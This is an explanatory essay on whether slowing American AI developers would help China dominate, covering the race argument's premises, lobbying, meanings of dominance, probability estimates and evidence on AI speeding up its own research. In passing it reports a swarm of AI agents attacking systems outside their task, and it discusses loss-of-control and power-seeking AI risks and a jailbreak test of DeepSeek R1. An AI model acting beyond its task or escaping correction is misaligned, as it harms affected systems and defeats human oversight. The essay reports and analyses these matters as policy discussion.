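# Would restraining American AI companies make Chinese Communist Party dominance more likely?

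## The argument that American restraint helps China, and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2018, American politicians and technology executives have argued that rules which slow American AI companies would let Chinese companies overtake them, and that the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China as a one-party state, could then use this advantage to dominate other countries. Restraint here means any rule or choice that limits what American AI developers build, release or sell, ranging from mild measures, such as a duty to publish safety tests, to a full halt to development.

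The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that AI systems already write software and find security flaws in it. If they keep improving, they will do the work of scientists, weapons engineers and intelligence analysts, faster than people can and in greater numbers than any government could hire. The country with the best systems would gain in all of those fields at once, and since AI has begun to help build better AI, its advantage could grow until no other country could catch up. American companies are ahead, but only by months, and a law made in Washington would bind them but not a laboratory in Hangzhou. Proponents also argue that regulating too little is the easier mistake to correct, because a democracy can add rules next year but may never regain a lead it has lost to a one-party state.

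Four premises carry the argument:

- (A) A lead in frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, would bring dominance, a position from which one state can impose its terms on the others and keep doing so.
- (B) The American lead is small enough to lose.
- (C) China would keep its pace if America slowed.
- (D) Restraint would cost America more than its lead.

The last three terms can be combined to calculate a lead in months. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers are six months ahead and that both countries normally advance at the same speed. A testing rule that sets American progress back by one month leaves a lead of five months. A complete halt of twelve months puts China six months ahead. But if Chinese developers rely on American work, and advance at only half their usual speed when there is no new American work to use, the same halt leaves the two countries level.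 Much therefore depends on which restraint someone is proposing, and an argument that a year-long halt would be ruinous shows very little about a testing rule.

Premise D, read strictly, is stronger than the argument needs. Restraint that used up only half the lead would still make Chinese dominance somewhat more likely, because a smaller lead leaves less room for bad luck. But the added risk would then be smaller, and anyone deciding on the rule would have to weigh it against the accidents and misuse that the rule prevents. Those who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI also deny that regulating too little is the mistake that can be corrected a year later.

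*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) divides the argument slightly differently, into three assumptions: that a period of fast, deregulated development produces a lasting lead, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards leaves a country safer on balance. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all three. He does not list China's pace separately, although premise C is the one that most people who make the argument take for granted.

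### The basic terms

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. To train a model, developers feed it text, computer code and other data, and specialised chips adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's answers improve. Compute is the processing power that the chips supply for training and for running the finished model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months.

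*Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. This is why export controls, the American and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are important. Capability can also pass from one developer to another without any transfer of chips. Some developers release open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run. Others use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

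### How the argument reached policy

American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used that worry to argue against restrictions at home, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea and the lobbying behind it. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

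In government, the argument at first led to more state action. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was not sufficiently prepared. It called for more public research funding, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. After ChatGPT was released the next month, several senior members of the administration came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was close. They also came to believe that whoever got there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological superiority great enough to achieve complete dominance.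 From this unqualified version of premise A, the administration concluded that America should slow China down, and it saw no contradiction in also requiring American developers to report basic safety information.

Donald Trump continued to treat AI as a race with China but changed the policy response. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Vice President JD Vance feared that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites his remark alongside similar ones from members of Congress in both parties. Senator Ted Cruz,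 a Republican, wanted to outrace China and spare developers "European style regulations", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives tried to put the argument into law by passing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Lobbyists called the moratorium important in the race against China, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. It never became law. Abiri notes that its proponents had claimed America would lose the AI race without it. That is a very strong claim to make about state rules of every sort, whether they would have delayed a developer by a week or a year. That summer the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The opening sentence places the United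 States in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the plan's proposals include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules and building data centres faster.

By September 2026 the argument had moved from state laws to the speed of AI development. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". According to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be referring to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their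 task. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that, if coordinated, it need not sacrifice the American lead.

House Speaker Mike Johnson quickly replied, telling Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us". Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, took this as a rejection of any government regulation of AI development. Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium on development because he said America would lose its edge, and added that companies could slow themselves down if they wished (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. Johnson was responding to a much stricter measure than what Amodei had proposed, which is common in this debate. Trump's version of the argument, reported by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, was that "whoever wins AI wins".

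Bessent's position was more mixed. He told a House committee that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that at the same hearing he insisted that AI companies stay liable for the harm their products do, and accused them of asking for both a slowdown and a liability waiver. (The waiver in Amodei's essay covered only safety conversations between companies.) Liability costs developers money and may make them hold a product back, so Bessent evidently thinks America can accept some restraint, even though he sees no tomorrow after a Chinese victory.

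### Who makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

Many of the people who invoke China have a financial interest in the answer, and the largest group of them wants lighter rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site included the claim that the bill would let China take the lead. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran similar advertisements the following year. In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every request to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer reported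 all of these cases.

Military contractors have gained too. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay in 2024 arguing that America must beat China to AGI. He soon launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in chips, energy and data centres. The companies disagree about export controls, and each takes the position that suits its business. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which sells models and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls.

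The advocates of restraint have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Rules that keep competitors in their current positions benefit the leader. Anthropic has since gone public, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei published a second essay on pacing, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The Chinese commentators in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, regard both American positions, pacing and racing, as ways to contain China. The history of the lobbying appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned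 with catastrophic risks and closely linked to Anthropic, as the article discloses.

People who make this argument out of self-interest can still be right, because whether China would overtake a slower America doesn't depend on who pays to advertise the claim. Their motive explains why the argument appears so often and in support of such different requests, and it is a good reason to check the facts they cite. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

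### The main camps

Those who want to accelerate AI development accept all four premises, or at least talk as if they do. This group includes Trump, Johnson, Cruz and most of the companies that lobby against regulation. Its members disagree about chips. Sacks has argued that America wins when the world, including China, runs on American technology, while Bessent wants to keep other countries from getting the most advanced chips.

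A second camp, whose best-known member is Amodei, would restrain American developers at home while tightening the chip controls. He accepts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that America's lead is limited, and he wants to prolong America's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and outlined a law to slow the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, that law should go together with export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. A country can slow down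 and still widen its lead if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America, though the two aims are in obvious tension, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* emphasises.

Others accept premise C and would therefore support restraint only under a treaty that also binds China. Such a treaty would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance, and that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. If such a ban bound only American companies, the argument from China would apply to it fully.

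The last camp rejects the race framing. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, and that discoveries leak so fast that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. They think an American lead is worth having, much as it is in any other industry, but object to treating it as a reason to skip the usual weighing of costs and benefits. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes a similar view but concedes that America cannot simply stop while China continues. He says premise A lacks an explanation of which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

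## What Chinese Communist Party dominance would mean

People who warn of Chinese dominance mean at least three different things by it, and they rarely say which. The worst is permanent control, where China gains power over all other states and nobody can take it away. A milder one is primacy, where China becomes the strongest military and economic power, as Britain was in the nineteenth century. The mildest is influence, which China would gain as other countries adopted its technical standards, bought its surveillance systems and ran its AI models.

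### Permanent control, primacy and influence

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way a state could gain permanent control. It would build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and use it to forcibly stop every other AI programme. Other countries could then never catch up, because they would need a superintelligence of their own. AI might also protect that state's rulers at home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" among the ways AI could concentrate power. Rulers with machines that reliably obey would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or join a revolt.

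Primacy is the more familiar kind of dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that automated labour could become the basis of economic competitiveness and that military AI could let a state dominate its rivals. They think states seek this kind of power mostly because they fear one another. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) gives an example from China, where developers publish open models that factories, logistics networks and robot makers can use cheaply, so the country's strengths in AI and manufacturing reinforce each other. A country that gained a lot from this could outproduce its rivals in weapons as well as consumer goods. But its rivals could still form alliances, copy its methods and wait for it to make mistakes, and its primacy could end, as Britain's did when other countries industrialised.

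As for influence, if a government buys a Chinese system for monitoring social media and runs its ministries on a Chinese model that avoids certain subjects, Beijing gains some leverage over it and some say in what its officials read. The government can change supplier later, though at a cost. Abiri quotes an American warning about this kind of influence, that the party could "set the rules of the game for AI".

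Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" only makes sense if he means permanent control. Aschenbrenner meant that too, since he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Schumer's warning about falling behind everywhere describes primacy. Vance's "enslaved" suggests permanent control, but he used it for something closer to influence. Trump's slogan fits all three meanings. The same body can also shift from one meaning to another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the commission behind *Two Loops* recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but two years later the commission was writing about factories.

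### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the fear in much more detail than any of these speakers. In its good scenario, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation by Chinese developers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies, and democracies write the rules for AI.

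In the bad scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers have gained more access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives Beijing significant influence over those markets.

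Chinese firms remain slightly behind American ones in this scenario, although Anthropic's summary of the paper mentions them "even overtaking America" and an "authoritarian triumph". In May 2026 the company estimated the American lead at "at least several months", so the gap it fears in 2028 is not very different from the one it saw then. The difference is in how widely each country uses its models. The result is a contest for primacy, with a good deal of Chinese influence, and Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson that it has no finish line. The paper's scenarios vary chip controls, distillation and the adoption of AI, but they don't test what happens if America regulates its own developers. Anthropic also worries that a close race would make governments reluctant to require responsible development. The paper therefore offers little support to people who cite China as a reason to reject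 domestic safety rules.

Anthropic stands to gain from its other requests as well as from the chip controls. Action against distillation would protect its models from cheap imitation, and a government campaign to export American AI would help it find customers.

### How the party uses AI now

Research institutes have documented much of the conduct that Anthropic describes. For *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study.

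Researchers have found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which need them because the law requires every platform to police its own content. A national standard also directs developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Police use AI for surveillance, prisons have adopted it, and Beijing is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. The government is also developing, and in some cases testing, systems that analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market is small, so the state pays for the work.

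Some of this reaches other countries. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and say it wants to use the minority-language systems along the Belt and Road, its network of overseas infrastructure projects. They also traced AI fishing platforms to Chinese vessels in the waters of Mauritania and Vanuatu, where the platforms are already adding to the fleets' advantage over local fishers.

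The evidence on military AI mostly shows what China's armed forces want to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for systems to support commanders' decisions, find American ships and submarines, recognise people by face and gait, and generate deepfakes. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, though the collection leaves out anything classified.

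The PLA is also turning to commercial language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports similar requests for models from other leading Chinese developers. Two U.S. House committees later found a notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for it to support "intelligent attack". According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used the model.

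Published research describes a few uses of the technology. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank a security model so that it could run inside street cameras and pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. Researchers in one PLA unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could handle sensitive code inside military networks. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) confirmed the papers Cheung had studied and found about two dozen further cases. China rejects the accusation that its developers extract capabilities from American models without permission, and says American firms do much the same.

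All this is good evidence of what the party would do with better AI, but much weaker evidence that American restraint would make things worse. The party built these systems while Chinese developers were behind, and it does not need the world's best model to censor its own citizens or sell cameras abroad. A Chinese lead would probably matter more for hacking, because the first country with a new capability can use it before others have fixed their software.

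Sources disagree about whether AI could make party rule permanent, at least inside China. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Ryan and colleagues found that censorship still relies on human reviewers for political and cultural judgment, but expect this need to shrink. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that these states rule partly through fear, which doesn't work on software, and that they justify their rule by economic growth, while competing in AI exposes them to booms and crashes. The argument about fear assumes that the regime fails to control its AI, and an AI that the Chinese security services could not control might also endanger everyone else.

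### What "more likely" means

"More likely" can be defined exactly. Let O stand for "China overtakes America in AI" and D for dominance, in whichever of the three senses the speaker has chosen. If restraint affects D only by changing the chance of O, then

added probability of D = [P(O with restraint) − P(O without)] × [P(D if O) − P(D if not O)].

The first bracket is how much restraint raises the chance of being overtaken. It depends on the size of the American lead, China's pace and how much the restraint slows American companies (premises B, C and D). The second bracket is how much being overtaken raises the chance of dominance (premise A). If either bracket is zero, restraint adds no risk of dominance.

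Suppose, using invented figures, that restraint raises the chance of China overtaking from 10 to 25 per cent, and that dominance is 20 per cent likely if China overtakes and 2 per cent likely if it doesn't. Restraint then adds 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, to the total risk of dominance, which rises from 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. Opponents and supporters of the restraint could both cite this result truthfully, because the risk rises by about 70 per cent but dominance remains unlikely.

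The result means little unless the speaker defines D. Suppose D means that China gains a great deal of influence, with a probability of 60 per cent if it overtakes America and 40 per cent if it stays slightly behind. Then the same restraint adds 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 3 percentage points. That is about the same as the earlier figure, but the harm is much smaller and easier to reverse. Speakers who use the probabilities for influence but describe the harm as permanent control make the danger sound greater than either definition would justify.

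The assumption that restraint works only through O can also be wrong. In Anthropic's bad scenario, China gains ground even though its models are still behind, because it uses them more widely. A rule that kept American hospitals and factories from using AI could therefore strengthen China even if American models stayed ahead. Restraint can also make Chinese dominance less likely. For example, a duty to guard models against theft might slow American developers a little and Chinese developers more.

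### The other outcomes that restraint might change

The added 2.7 points have to be weighed against the dangers that restraint might reduce. One is loss of control, in which advanced AI pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop it. Rendall and colleagues list this as one of three dangers of a race, along with war and being overtaken, and think it could end in human extinction. They report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at one half or more. Such an AI might not escape human control, so this figure isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it suggests that the danger should be included in the comparison.

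Suppose someone considers loss of control exactly as bad as Chinese dominance. With the same invented figures, and leaving economic costs aside, the restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control by more than 2.7 percentage points. If they consider loss of control twice as bad, the threshold is 1.35 points. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that governments will not make this comparison. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

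American restraint could also increase the risk of losing control of AI if it let less careful developers reach the most dangerous systems first. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That test measured how easily people could misuse the model, not the risk of losing control of it, but the result does suggest less investment in safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would do so, since the Trump administration has shown little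 concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals that people give it. Using a lead this way is also a form of restraint, so Aschenbrenner's argument supports having a lead but doesn't show that America should never use it up.

The other danger is that a few Americans gain the power that people fear the party would have. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over other states, as the case for racing assumes, it also gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters. They conclude that liberal democracy would probably not survive an American victory. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this might happen inside a company that keeps its best systems for its own use. The company could acquire intelligence and cyber capabilities that only states now have.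 A coup normally needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot, but advanced AI might let a small group carry one out. The company could also gain power without planning to, if the government came to depend on its systems.

Whether restraint reduces this danger depends on its form. Rules that make companies tell outsiders what they are building would probably help. A rule that closed down every developer except one government project would put even more power in one place.

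### Would Chinese leadership be worse than American?

People who consider Chinese leadership far worse point mainly to how the party already rules. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that AI has done harm in democracies too, through biased policing software and automated demands that welfare recipients repay debts they did not owe. They think the difference is intent, since such harm usually comes from neglect or commercial pressure in democracies, while in China it is the purpose of the system. Americans can also sue their government, report on it and vote it out. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, some advocates of an American lead want democracies to use it to offer other countries a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if they agree not to build superintelligence. These advocates consider this the best available chance but do not promise that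 it would work.

Sceptics answer that none of this guarantees what an American government would do with unlimited power. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators in the United States. Another argument is that a party so preoccupied with keeping power would quickly shut down any AI that threatened it. That is possible, but officials in a one-party state also have strong reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, including evidence that an AI is dangerous.

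The strength of each side's case depends on what dominance means. If it means primacy or influence, American elections and courts would keep working, and people who value political freedom have good reason to prefer American leadership, but the stakes are lower because other countries could recover. If it means permanent control, the stakes are enormous, and America's advantage is less certain because it depends on checks that the owner of a superintelligence might be able to ignore. Some advantage remains, because American institutions might hold or the people in charge might choose to share power, whereas China has no independent courts or competitive elections that could restrain the party. How much weight to give that chance depends on one's judgment of American politics as well as of China.

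## Whether a lead in frontier AI would bring dominance

In most industries, a company that is six months ahead earns more money for a while and gains little else. People who accept premise A think AI is different, because a lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually choose milder words. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Mateusz, 2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, examines their case. It cites Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage", and treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. The terms are not quite equivalent, since America has had the strongest armed forces in the world for decades and still cannot dictate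 to Russia or China, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### How months could turn into permanence

Recursive self-improvement might make a small lead permanent. AI systems would do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which would then do the next round of research faster. The country with the most capable systems would therefore also improve them fastest.

In an invented example of this effect, America starts at level 6 and China at level 0, where each level is a month of progress at today's speed. Under steady progress, both countries advance one level a month. In the accelerating case, when either country reaches level 6, AI takes over much of its research and its progress doubles to two levels a month. Its progress doubles again at levels 12 and 18, then stops at level 24 because of some limit, such as a shortage of chips.

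| Month | Gap, steady progress | America, accelerating | China, accelerating | Gap, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 5.25 | 6 | 24 | 5.25 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 11.25 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

With acceleration, the gap triples in about five months and peaks at more than a year and a half of ordinary progress. China still reaches every level exactly six months after America, but the gap widens because America makes more progress in those six months. Six months after America reaches the limit, China catches up. America's advantage would last only if the limit were too far off to matter, or if America used the few months when the gap was wide to stop China's programme.

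In the same example, a rule that delayed America by one month at the start would shrink the widest gap only from 18.75 levels to 17.5. A delay of more than six months would put China ahead when the acceleration began, and its lead would then widen. The example assumes that both countries have the same chips and that neither copies the other. China would take longer than six months to follow if it had fewer chips, and less time if it stole methods.

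Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead of this kind would last. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves, unless the gains are exponential, and they point out that technologies normally bring diminishing returns. They also expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the final limits, and China may have the advantage in some of these.

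### Whether the loop is strong enough

Two effects work against each other. Better AI can do more research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect wins. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour or compute, and they track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model to a given level. In simplified notation, their condition is

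a + (b × c) > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of more capable AI on that discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If the left side is 0.8, algorithms that are 10 per cent better yield only about 8 per cent more new improvement, so the growth rate falls and the burst dies out. If it is 1.2, they yield about 12 per cent more, and growth speeds up.

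Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one measure of AI capability. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They describe the calculation as rough, and because the figure has been rising, they don't rule out that it will pass 15 per cent soon.

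Passing it would not guarantee an explosion. AI might improve only some parts of the process, and chip software that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI might also improve mainly at narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, and less at the other work an economy needs. This second possibility matters a great deal for premise A, because a country can't dominate others with a model that is good only at building models.

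Compute is another possible limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what would happen if nearly superintelligent AI systems, each as productive as the best human researchers, increased the supply of research talent 1,000-fold. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the number of chips stays the same. The group uses this result to argue that China cannot make up for a shortage of chips with a larger pool of scientists. The figure is a modelled estimate, and even a 25-fold acceleration would fit more than twelve years of ordinary progress into six months. The group expects America to have the advantage if AI takes over research in 2027 or 2028, but China to be in a strong position if that happens in the 2030s, when it may be making large numbers of its own chips.

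The best measurements so far come from one company, Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

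Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

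Staff who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People judge their own productivity badly, so this figure deserves little weight. But if it is even roughly right, a twelvefold gain for individual researchers has produced only a twofold gain for the company, as we would expect if chips and other inputs limit research.

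METR's findings make a strong loop more plausible than it seemed in September, when Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate. But they don't show that the loop would sustain itself if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing. METR also found that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but one year's data from one company is weak evidence for that forecast.

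Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the evidence "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If he is right, competitors could copy some of what makes Anthropic fast, so its advantage depends partly on secrecy.

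### The case for racing, step by step

Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims:

1. It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for America to have that advantage first.
3. America can build such AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying to build it is America's best bet, even if China reacts by racing or by trying to stop the project.

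People usually argue about the fourth claim and take the others for granted. Even Arbel and Tokson come close to granting the first, since they accept that superintelligence might bring strategic advantages that humans could not counter. They object that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

Mateusz concentrates on the third. He argues that great superiority often fails to produce control, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven visitors away with stone-age technology. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain by conquering it. The wars are better evidence, but in them America wanted to decide who governed those countries, which an AI leader would not need to do. A state that wanted only to keep its rival from building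 advanced AI could destroy the rival's data centres and leave its government in place, though it would have to keep watching and might have to attack again.

On the fourth claim, a race could leave America stronger than China but worse off than if neither had raced. If neither side can gain a decisive advantage, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with proxy wars and the added danger that one side gives AI control over nuclear weapons. America might instead gain enough of an advantage to win a war with heavy losses, but not enough to impose its terms without fighting. Advocates of racing rarely explain what America should do then. Amodei is a partial exception, since he has proposed that democracies offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

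China might also act before the race is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. Arbel and Tokson fear a worse response, in which a country that expects a rival to neutralise its defences strikes first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, because it thinks waiting is riskier.

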